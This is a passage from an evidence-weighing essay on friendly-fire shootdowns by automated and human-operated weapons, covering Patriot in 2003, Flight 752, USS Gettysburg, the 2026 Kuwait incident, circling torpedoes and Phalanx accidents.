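After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, Patriot commanders wanted an additional check before any missile was launched. According to Hawley, they had units keep the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. This held the missiles back, but if the computer already had a target, an order to bring a launcher to ready was in effect an order to fire.

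On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back from the Karbala area to the carrier Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, the Patriot system generated a false ballistic missile track because of electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

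Some of this is inference. Hawley and his colleagues had read documents from the official inquiries and interviewed people around Fort Bliss, then the home of Army air defence, but he does not quote the director. He asserts that the director only meant to prepare, and supposes that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. He also says he has never believed the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. Hawley reconstructs the missile's last seconds too. The PAC-3, the newest Patriot missile at the time, destroys its target by colliding with it and uses its own seeker as it gets close. Hawley thinks the seeker searched for the ballistic missile, detected nothing there and picked up White's jet.

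US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account in a summary described by the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command post, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and decided that the missile was aimed at the battery itself. Each site's report made the others more confident. The command post then ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain why the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile.

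The accounts differ on what the command post ordered, but Hawley's has independent support. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gave the same sequence of events ten months before Central Command released its summary. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with the battalion but left the battery before the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed sources for that night. They told him that an officer at the command post ordered the battery to bring its launchers up, and that this set off an automated launch of two missiles. Pressing one button would have shown whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone could check.

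Riggs's sources were not always reliable. He writes in one passage that the Tornado appeared as a cruise missile and in another that it appeared as a ballistic missile, but the British board established that it appeared as neither. Better records may never emerge because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

His account is more reliable for the weeks before the invasion, when he and his crew were in the command post and saw false missile tracks appear on the screens. On one occasion an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative but did not get one. A battery in Jordan had already seen false tracks, but according to an internal Army document, nobody told the units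 in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines.

In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggests that the tracks came from interference between Patriot radars. A radar measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to return. If a second Patriot radar nearby is illuminating the same aircraft in the same mode, the first may receive the second one's echo and process it as its own. An echo that arrives a tenth of a millisecond late corresponds to an extra 30 kilometres of travel, there and back, so the radar places a false target, or ghost, about 15 kilometres behind the aircraft. The ghost is also higher than the aircraft because the radar is pointing upwards. As the aircraft flies on, the ghost can appear to fall with the speed and steepness of a short-range ballistic missile. The evidence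 for this supports only an informed guess, but the mechanism fits the interference that Hawley mentions.

Postol's explanation would also bring the two accounts of White's death closer together. Central Command wrote that operators mistook an aircraft for a missile, while Hawley described a false missile track and an aircraft that happened to be nearby. The kind of ghost Postol describes fits parts of both accounts, because there is no object at its apparent position but a real aircraft on the same line of sight produces it. White's presence near the track would then have been less of a coincidence than Hawley supposes, since his own jet would have produced the track and been in the missile's path.

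If this is right, the reports that reinforced one another are harder to excuse. Similar radars running the same software can make the same mistake, and the command post depended on what the two batteries sent it, so their agreement did not amount to three independent confirmations. Crowe had made the same point about the Vincennes, where several people who believed the aircraft was descending had been listening to each other.

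About 100 miles to the south, another battery nearly shot down the second F/A-18. Riggs's sources say that the aircraft's symbol changed from an unknown to a ballistic missile and an order to launch arrived, but the officers were further back and so had more time, which they used to look at the flight data. The next day, the radar of the battery that had shot White down displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but its commanders did not trust the system enough to act.

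### The F-16

In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system. The Defense Science Board gives no further detail. Government Executive reported that the battery had targeted the F-16 first, after its crew left it to run automatically while they took cover. It also reported that the radar had mistaken the aircraft for an enemy.

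If so, this was the purest example of automatic operation in the war, since nobody was at the console to stop an engagement. Neither account explains why the battery did not fire. The incident also shows that a false classification can lead to further errors, because a pilot whose aircraft is treated as a target has good reason to think the radar is hostile. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* counted the loss of White's jet as the third known time in the war that a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy.

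### Four inquiries

Four bodies published findings on the shootdowns, and they looked for causes in different places.

| Inquiry | Main causes | Outcome or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| RAF board of inquiry (Tornado only) | Eight factors, five of them in how the Americans had programmed, equipped, trained and directed the battery | IFF check after take-off; cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure; closer planning of airspace |
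| US Central Command | Tornado: failed transponder. F/A-18: operators at three sites who made the same error | No disciplinary action |
| Defense Science Board | Unreliable Mode 4 IFF, poor links between air-defence systems, largely automatic operation | Repair Mode 4; share the air picture; give operators more control |
| Army Research Laboratory | Automation introduced without regard for the people who must supervise it; crews who relied on it too much | Redesign the operators' role; develop real expertise in crews |

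The accounts differ most over the Tornado. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports Central Command's conclusion that the failed transponder led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have saved it. But Patriot treated the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility, which is reasonable only if friendly aircraft nearly always reply, and they did not. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. According to the Army briefing that Government Executive described, earlier tests had shown that transponders could jam when too many systems queried them at once. A transponder failure was foreseeable, and a sound system would have had another way to recognise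 the Tornado.

The inquiries into the F/A-18 shootdown reached different conclusions about the soldiers' conduct. Central Command announced that no discipline was warranted, but the press report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the command's investigators found unspecified violations of standard launch procedures. Hawley says that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. He thought this unfair because the board was judging, with hindsight, people who had done what the Army taught them.

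Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team studied the question during the summer and autumn of 2004 and traced the trouble to decades of decisions by designers, testers, trainers and commanders. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. The developers never fully corrected the fault, and they assumed that operators would catch the errors without testing whether they could. Operator training did not cover the fault either. The team also quotes the Army's classified inquiry, which judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

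Much of the public explanation therefore comes from one man, who had warned of trouble and had some reason to want his warnings confirmed. The best check on his account is the Defense Science Board task force, which finished work in June 2004, four months before he briefed Vane. It also concluded that the crews had too little control over a system they had learned to trust.

Hawley's diagnosis of automation bias fits the Tornado case well but White's battalion less well, because Riggs saw soldiers there who doubted their screens every day and struggled to tell false tracks from real ones. His sources described the track on 2 April as unlike any earlier false track, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself. The crew seem to have believed it because it passed the informal tests they had devised. Better training might have given them a better test, but at the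 time even Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice.

### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the targets were friendly. Vane considered that rate unacceptable. A very low error rate would have been enough to produce it, so the figure is not evidence that Patriot could scarcely tell friend from foe.

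Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign. Suppose that one friendly sortie in 20,000 ends in a wrong engagement. The expected number of friendly aircraft engaged is then 41,000 ÷ 20,000, or about 2. Patriot also engaged all nine of the enemy missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The friendly share is 2 ÷ (2 + 9), or 18 per cent. In general, with *N* friendly sorties, an error rate of *p* per sortie and *M* enemy missiles engaged, the share is

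*Np* ÷ (*Np* + *M*).

The result depends as much on the mix of traffic as on the weapon. With the same error rate and 900 enemy missiles, closer to the heavy attack for which designers had automated the system, the friendly share would have been about 0.2 per cent. To keep the friendly share to 1 per cent in Iraq in 2003, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board made this point when it called the operating philosophy a poor match for a war with 4,000 friendly flights to every enemy missile.

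The figure of one in 20,000 is only an illustration, because two shootdowns are too few to fix a rate. A standard 95 per cent interval runs from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. Sorties are also a crude measure of exposure. Many never came near a Patriot, while others passed several of the 60 or so batteries, and the Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. The errors were not independent either. The conditions that produced one false track could produce another minutes later, and the second F/A-18 was nearly shot down that way.

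The figure also measures the machine and its crew together. Riggs wrote of hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If there were even 200, false missile symbols on Patriot screens outnumbered real ones by more than 20 to 1, and crews held their fire on almost all of the false ones. The computer alone would have had a much worse record. This is an argument for keeping people in the decision. It is also why "trust the system" was such poor advice, since operators should doubt even a fairly accurate alarm when real targets are that rare.

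### Warnings before the war and changes after it

Hawley says he foresaw the shootdowns. In 1992, while working on a project for the air-defence community at Fort Bliss, he wrote a paper on research into how people supervise automated systems and argued, without success, for caution with the automatic mode. After the shootdowns he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that it had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in the war.

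That paper was not published until 2005, and the published version discusses the 2003 war, so a reader cannot tell which passages are from 1992. Better evidence comes from Hawley (1994), *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, which reports on work he did in the year from October 1992. Hawley warns that operators who mostly monitor lose track of the situation and lose their skills, and that they may be slow to notice something abnormal and take too long to decide. The drawbacks of clumsy automation, he adds, are often most apparent in critical events and at a high tempo of operations. The general warning had therefore been written down nine years before the invasion. Hawley also considers automation unavoidable in air defence, because the time available is too short for anything else. He thinks specialists in his field predict the kinds of error well but are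 very bad at predicting when errors will happen and how many there will be.

After 1991, the Army assigned less experienced soldiers to its Patriot crews and trained them less, on the common belief that a more automated system requires less skill from its operators. Hawley argues that it requires more, because the machine handles the routine cases and leaves operators with the unusual ones, which demand a deep knowledge of how the machine reaches its conclusions. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

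The first change after White's death was that the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so this largely removed Patriot from the war. The batteries fired no more missiles, and luckily no more came for them to intercept. As of 2017, the Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot.

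Later changes addressed the problem more directly. *Not by widgets alone*, Hawley's 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal, describes a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. This gives commanders the control they had sought by putting launchers on standby, without the risk that an order to ready the launchers will cause them to fire. The Army also tried out a larger command team at battalion level, similar in concept to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought that two people in a van should make such decisions. The Vincennes had such a center, so more information and more people do not rule out a mistaken engagement, but they do address the isolation of the battery that shot down the Tornado.

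Training changed least. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to their lessons and began to teach crews how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley's team demonstrated a new kind of course, in which crews repeatedly practised difficult cases under expert instructors. Units could afterwards buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the method and continued to reassign people before they were proficient.

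In 2006 the Army tested new software that its developers had written largely to correct the faults of 2003. Hawley, whose team evaluated the soldiers' performance, reports that simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", as were the dropped and wrongly matched tracks that lead to them. The formal request to release the software to units nevertheless included little about these problems. A few years later the Pentagon's director of operational testing found that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

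By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right, which Hawley considered perhaps the most important change. He still thought such incidents would always be possible and called them "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a system's complexity makes inevitable. He wrote that errors like those of 2003 were still occurring in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced a situation they had not seen before.

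## Air-defence shootdowns from 2020 to 2026

Air-defence forces have continued to shoot down aircraft by mistake. In January 2020 an Iranian missile unit destroyed a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran. In December 2024 an American cruiser shot down a jet from the aircraft carrier it was protecting, and in March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American fighters. Iran and Canada have published rival accounts of the airliner's loss, and the US Navy has released a long but partly redacted investigation report on the cruiser incident. The public evidence on the Kuwaiti shootdowns is little more than a short official statement and leaks to the press.

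### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two air bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the US drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected the Americans to strike back, so the Revolutionary Guard moved mobile missile units into position around Tehran. Airliners kept using the city's international airport. Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, took off at 6:12 a.m., and about three minutes later one of the units fired two missiles at it. All 176 people aboard died. Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft.

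The weapon was a Russian-made Tor-M1 (SA-15), a short-range system that carries its radar, missiles and crew on one vehicle. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a chain of four errors and concludes that the aircraft would have survived if any one of them had not happened.

The first error came when the crew moved the vehicle and failed to realign its direction system with north. Everything on the operator's screen then appeared 107 degrees clockwise of its true direction, a figure that Iran later corrected to 105. The airliner was south-east of the unit, on a bearing of 143 degrees, and was flying north-west on a course of 309. The operator saw a contact on a bearing of 250 degrees and a course of 52, which seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. Adding 107 degrees to the true figures gives a bearing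 of 250 and a course of 56, which is consistent with this explanation.

The operator tried to report the contact to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He classified the contact as a threat and fired. Under Iranian procedures, an operator who could not reach the centre had no authority to fire.

General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force, said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. According to the times in the Iranian report, the operator had longer. He first fired about 45 seconds after the target was detected and 20 seconds after he tried to call the centre. He waited another 30 seconds, saw that the target was still flying, and fired again.

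The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) points out that a wrong north reference changes a contact's apparent direction but not its speed or vertical movement. Despite the misalignment, the operator should therefore have had signs that he was looking at a climbing airliner, not an incoming missile, though nobody outside Iran knows how precisely his unit displayed altitude. Experts whom the Canadian team consulted suggested that he may have fixated on a sector he believed faced Iraq.

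Fifty-five of the dead were Canadian citizens, and Canada intended to seek compensation from Iran, so its government was not a neutral party. Its agreement with Iran on the central facts therefore carries particular weight. A team of Canadian public servants found nothing to contradict the claim that the operator mistook the airliner for a threat and fired without permission, and no evidence that anyone had planned the attack. The team used classified intelligence but had no access to the missile unit's recorders or to witnesses. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, the country's independent accident investigator, had only a limited role in the Iranian inquiry. According to its *Air transportation safety investigation A20F0002*, the board appointed an expert to review what Iran released.

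The two governments disagree mainly about whether the operator's superiors should have noticed the misalignment. The Canadian team argues that they should have if the unit was monitoring the nine flights that left the airport before Flight 752 that night, because those flights too would have appeared to come from the wrong direction. Iran says the crew introduced the misalignment at 4:54 a.m., when they moved the vehicle 100 metres. It says there would have been little chance to notice the error because the crew then left the unit on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off.

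Canada doubts this for two reasons. A vehicle that drives such a short distance under its own power does not normally need realigning. It would also be odd to leave a unit idle for more than an hour on a night when, in Hajizadeh's words, "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire". These objections are reasonable but rest on how such units usually operate. The team also believes the operator had discussed earlier flights with his commanders, but it infers this from Iran's stated procedures and cites no record of such a conversation.

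Canada's criticism of the decision to keep the airspace open is better supported. Iran had rated the risk of mistaking an airliner leaving Tehran for an enemy as "low" and had not warned airlines. The US aviation regulator had barred American carriers from Iranian airspace at 3:40 a.m. because of the danger of misidentification, but its notice did not go to Ukraine. Iran's only safeguard for departures from Tehran was that the military had to approve each one. The military approved Flight 752, so someone in the air-defence network knew that an airliner was about to take off. Iran has never established whether that information reached the missile unit.

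Iran published its final report in March 2021. The official cause, as quoted in AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020*, is the launch of two missiles and the damage that followed. The investigators treated the military's conduct, apart from the operator's errors, as outside their remit. They had given a good argument against this exclusion in their 2020 report, where they warned that if investigators remove the guilty individuals but leave the underlying factors in place, those factors will "still be lurking for others".

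Nothing in either account suggests that the radar or the missiles malfunctioned. The radar displayed directions from the reference the crew had given it, and the missiles flew when the operator launched them. The only equipment failure Iran reports is the lost message. Canada could not confirm that the operator sent one, and thinks an overloaded network is more likely than jamming to have caused the loss. It is unclear whether the unit could have identified the airliner electronically. Flight 752's transponder was working, but some Russian IFF sets query aircraft on a different radio band from civil transponders. The operator commanded the launch based on wrong information, much of which the crew had created when they set up the vehicle.

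### USS Gettysburg and its own carrier's aircraft

In December 2024 the carrier Harry S. Truman was in the Red Sea fighting the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that was firing drones and missiles at ships. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, an Aegis ship of the same class as the Vincennes, was in charge of the carrier group's air defence. In the early hours of 22 December, the Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the Truman.

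Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier group, oversaw the Navy's 152-page investigation. The fullest accounts of its contents are Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

The problems began hours before the launches. The Truman's aircraft attacked Houthi targets that evening under a plan that the Gettysburg's crew had not helped to write, and not every unit received the air-defence briefing. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, failed for about three hours. The Houthis struck back sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the attacking jets to defend the ships. The change surprised Captain Justin Hodges of the Gettysburg, who called his superiors to express concern.

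As the jets returned, the cruiser's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the launches. A radar aircraft overhead was also having problems with its radar. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch in the combat information center changed during this period, and the new operators did not know that the ship's IFF system was faulty. Their screens showed two of the returning Super Hornets as "unknown", and the crew took the first for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile.

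That aircraft was a tanker on its approach to the carrier. Its pilot and weapons officer saw the launch and assumed the cruiser was shooting at a drone. The missile turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. About a minute later the Gettysburg fired at a second jet, which had recently taken fuel from the first. Its pilot lit the afterburners and told his colleague to wait one more second before ejecting. The motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

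Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and a lawyer on the carrier group's staff had noticed friendly symbols where the supposed missile should have been. But the group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute, so a quick order might not have saved the tanker, but the delay mattered more for the aircraft still in the air. TWZ reports that people either ignored calls to cease fire or failed to hear them.

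The equipment clearly failed in this case. The IFF system had broken down repeatedly during the deployment, sometimes displaying out-of-date replies, leaving out encrypted ones, or failing to match replies to radar data. A Navy officer told reporters that some of the problem was in software and affected ships "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

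That failure led to a shootdown because people treated the system as if it worked. The crew had tolerated the faults for weeks without reporting them properly, and the investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were functioning. A missing IFF reply could then look like a sign of hostility, as with the Tornado in 2003.

The investigators held Hodges responsible, concluding that his decision to fire "was neither responsible nor prudent", but added that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy had removed him from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the carrier group. The Navy blacked out any other penalties. Fliers had described the incident to squadron mates, and their accounts ended up on social media. The investigators found that the fliers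 were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing it from happening again.

Hodges fared worse than Captain Rogers of the Vincennes, although Rogers's equipment was working. In the Vincennes inquiry, Admiral Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted reasonably on what his crew told him, while the later investigators judged Hodges against "the totality of information available" to him. Rogers might well have failed that stricter test too, since a panel at his own console showed the correct altitude.

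The Navy's short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It leaves out the IFF and Link 16 faults, so anyone who read only the summary would take the shootdown for a purely human error. The full findings indicate that Hodges gave a command based on wrong information, which came from both broken equipment and a crew who did not know it was broken.

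### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the American campaign against Iran. Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six crew members ejected safely. The Kuwaiti defence ministry reported the losses first, according to Janes. Later that day, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), issued by CENTCOM, the American headquarters for the region, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses".

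CENTCOM's statement does not mention Patriot or AI, though many people would take "air defenses" to mean ground-based missiles, and Kuwait owns Patriot batteries. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* drew a lesson about AI in its title, but acknowledged that neither government had yet explained what had happened. It also quoted a retired service member who was puzzled by the incident because American personnel help allies operate weapons such as Patriot.

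By then the Wall Street Journal had reported a different explanation. In its account, which relied on three people familiar with initial reports, a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays the story, which TWZ could not confirm. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that Air & Space Forces Magazine published a similar report. This adds some support, but the newspaper and the magazine may have spoken to the same people, or to people who had read the same early findings.

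The official statement could describe either a Kuwaiti F/A-18 or a Patriot, since fighters are part of a country's air defences. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* notes that CENTCOM did not specify whether the fire came from the ground or the air. A CENTCOM spokesman quoted in The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) would not discuss Kuwaiti aircraft while the investigation was open. No official report on the cause appears to have followed, which isn't unusual, since the Navy took almost a year to release its investigation of the Gettysburg.

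It is well established that Kuwaiti forces shot down the three jets by mistake, and probable but unconfirmed that one fighter pilot did it. Nobody has publicly established why. A pilot who fired three missiles at three aircraft probably firmly believed they were hostile, which would not have been absurd with Iranian aircraft in the area. He may have seen something that misled him, or a controller on the ground may have told him that the contacts were Iranian. Faulty IFF or a wrong label sent to his cockpit by a computer could also have contributed. Automation could have played a part even if a human pilot fired the missiles, but there is no public evidence that it did. On present evidence, the incident is most likely another command given on wrong information, and it should not count as a case of a weapon choosing its own target.

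### Faults that recurred and faults that did not

Several weaknesses seen in 1988 and 2003 appeared again in Iran or the Red Sea. Too little is known about Kuwait to include it in the comparison.

| Earlier fault | Flight 752 | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|
| Crew cut off from the wider air picture (Tornado, 2003) | Message to the coordination centre did not get through, by Iran's account | Link 16 outages in the preceding weeks and hours |
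| No usable IFF reply (Tornado, 2003) | Unknown whether the unit could query a civil transponder | Faulty IFF aboard the ship |
| Known defects that the crew had not heard about (F/A-18, 2003) | No evidence | New watch unaware of the IFF fault |
| Poor coordination between air traffic and defenders (1988 and 2003) | Airport open beside missile units on high alert | Jets returning after the crew thought all had landed |
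| Doubts that did not stop the shooting (Vincennes, 1988) | No evidence | Weak challenge from the crew; calls for a ceasefire without effect |

In more than one case, the operators also expected an attack. The Iranian operator had heard alerts about cruise missiles, and the Gettysburg was under fire from real ones. An aircraft coming in to land can look like an attack because it is flying towards something the missile crew is there to protect, as the Tornado was in 2003 and the tanker was in 2024.

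The Vincennes crew falsely reported that their target was descending. The operator near Tehran may have similarly misread the airliner's speed or altitude, which the misalignment did not affect, but only the unit's recorders could show what the operator saw. There is no sign of such a misreading on the Gettysburg, where the crew's information itself was poor.

Patriot's mislabelling of aircraft as missiles has no clear parallel in the later cases. The Iranian operator classified the airliner himself. A parallel remains possible in the Gettysburg case, because public accounts do not establish whether a person or a program first identified the tanker as a cruise missile, and Navy officers admitted that Aegis had risky software faults.

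The published evidence does not suggest that any of these weapons fired in automatic mode, or that an order to prepare set off a launch, as apparently happened when a Patriot killed Lieutenant White. The Iranian operator and the captain of the Gettysburg each decided to fire, and the Kuwaiti pilot probably did too. A safeguard like Patriot's Weapon Safe feature would not have saved Flight 752 or the Truman's tanker, because the people in charge would have consented to the launch.

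## Automatic guns and homing torpedoes that hit their own side

Near Tehran and in the Red Sea, a person decided to launch each missile. Some weapons leave out that step and run a closed loop, in which a sensor measures where the weapon or its target is, a mechanism compares this with where it ought to be, and a motor corrects the difference. The loop repeats without human involvement, and when it goes wrong, people are usually too slow to interrupt it.

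### USS Tang and the circling torpedo

On the night of 24 to 25 October 1944, a torpedo fired by the American submarine USS Tang circled back and sank the submarine in the Taiwan Strait. The U.S. Navy's damage report dates the sinking to the 24th and Cold War Boats' *USS Tang (SS-306)* dates it to the 25th, probably because the attack ran past midnight.

Tang fired 24 torpedoes on that patrol. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang (SS-306)*, 22 hit enemy ships, one missed, and the last, which the crew had carefully checked, sank Tang. That torpedo broke the surface and curved to the left. Commander Richard O'Kane swung the submarine to get clear, but the torpedo struck near the stern about 20 seconds after launch. Seventy-eight men died. The nine survivors, including O'Kane, became prisoners of the Japanese.

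This torpedo steered by gyroscope and did not home on a target. The gyroscope held a fixed direction, and the steering gear moved the rudder whenever the torpedo's heading was wrong. After launch the torpedo turned onto the bearing the crew had chosen, and the rudder should then have returned to the centre. If the rudder jammed to one side, or a faulty gyroscope kept signalling an error that wasn't there, the torpedo would keep turning until it came back to where it started. The explosion destroyed the evidence, so nobody knows which part failed.

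By a rough calculation, O'Kane had to move Tang out of the torpedo's circular path, which was about as wide as the submarine was long. Tang's electric torpedoes ran at about 29 knots, or 15 metres a second. In 20 seconds one would cover 300 metres, the circumference of a circle 95 metres across. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang I (SS-306)* gives the submarine's length as 311 feet 6 inches, also 95 metres. O'Kane could not control the torpedo, because no wire or radio link connected it to the submarine.

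Amusing Planet (2019) counts at least 30 circular runs by torpedoes from American submarines during the war. Two of them killed people aboard Tang and USS Tullibee, which sank in March 1944 with one survivor. The turns were uncommanded, since the crews had ordered only the launches.

The German T-5 torpedo homed on the sound of propellers, including those of the U-boat that fired it, so it could come back without any fault in its steering. The wreck diver John Chatterton (2015) reports that a researcher told him the U-boat command twice instructed captains to dive deep after firing a T-5, in case it circled back. Chatterton was investigating the loss of a U-boat off the American coast, which other researchers attribute to depth charges. If a T-5 did sink its own U-boat, the crew would have commanded the launch but not intended the result.

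Later torpedoes carry an anti-circular-run device, which compares the torpedo's heading with its launch course. If the torpedo turns far enough to threaten the ship that fired it, the device shuts it down or keeps the warhead from exploding. The device needs its own reliable heading reference, because it could miss the turn if it depended on the same faulty gyroscope. A homing torpedo may also need to turn right round to pursue a target, so designers can add limits that do not depend on heading, such as a minimum distance before the warhead arms or the homing sensor switches on.

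### How Phalanx works

The Phalanx system carries its radar, computer and gun on a single mount. The US Navy tested it at sea in 1977 as a last defence against missiles that get past a ship's other weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists the jobs it does automatically, from search and threat evaluation to firing, kill assessment and ceasing fire. A 2004 US Navy fact file describes it as the only gun of its kind in service that could do all of this on its own.

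The search radar sweeps the sky around the ship. When it detects an object, the computer uses the object's speed and path to work out whether it could hit the ship. If it could, the tracking radar takes over and the gun turns to follow the object. Once the gun fires, the radar tracks both the bullets and the target, and the computer shifts the aim to close the gap between them. The gun stops when the radar no longer shows a threat.

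In the early versions, the computer assessed objects by how they moved, with no IFF reply or camera image to identify them. A falling wreck or a friendly aircraft could therefore qualify as a target.

Phalanx also has a standby setting and a semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, the crew must act quickly if they want it to hold fire. A 1991 Los Angeles Times graphic, *SHIELDING U.S. WARSHIPS*, shows the gun firing at 3,000 rounds a minute when a missile is about a mile away. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that mile in a little over five seconds. If a person takes two seconds to recognise a mistake and press a button, the gun will fire 100 rounds in that time.

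### Three accidents with Phalanx

On 10 October 1989, the American amphibious ships USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima were taking part in a firing exercise off the East Coast of the United States. In the usual account, the El Paso's Phalanx gun hit a target drone, then treated the falling wreckage as a continuing threat and fired again. Rounds struck the bridge of the Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer. The account of the second engagement comes from reference works, not a published Navy investigation, so it deserves some caution.

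If that account is right, the gun worked as designed. A falling drone still moves like something that might hit the ship, and the computer did not account for the friendly ship in the line of fire. The crew could have ordered the gun to hold fire once the drone was hit, but they had only the few seconds of its fall to realise they needed to.

The second accident happened in the Persian Gulf on 25 February 1991, during the war over Kuwait, and began with a false alarm. Iraq had earlier fired a Silkworm missile at the battleship USS Missouri, and Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* records that the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. The frigate USS Jarrett, escorting the Missouri, had not fired its Phalanx because the missile was out of range.

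According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, then saw smoke ashore and warned that a second missile was probably on its way. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. The Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar, and the chaff drifted between the two American ships. The Jarrett's Phalanx, already in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri. In a statement released more than six months after the war, the Navy called the damage superficial.

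In the official account, the Jarrett's gun also did what its crew had set it to do, and the crew had at most seconds to stop it. Drifting chaff is much slower than a missile, so sceptics suspect that an operator fired a few rounds by hand, but they have no direct evidence. Their objection is reasonable given how the Phalanx selects targets, but the official account is more likely.

The mistakes that people could have corrected came earlier, when Exeter's lookouts mistook smoke for a missile launch and nobody turned off automatic fire in the direction of the Missouri. Blocking that sector would have protected the battleship from the frigate's fire but also left a gap in the defence against missiles from that side.

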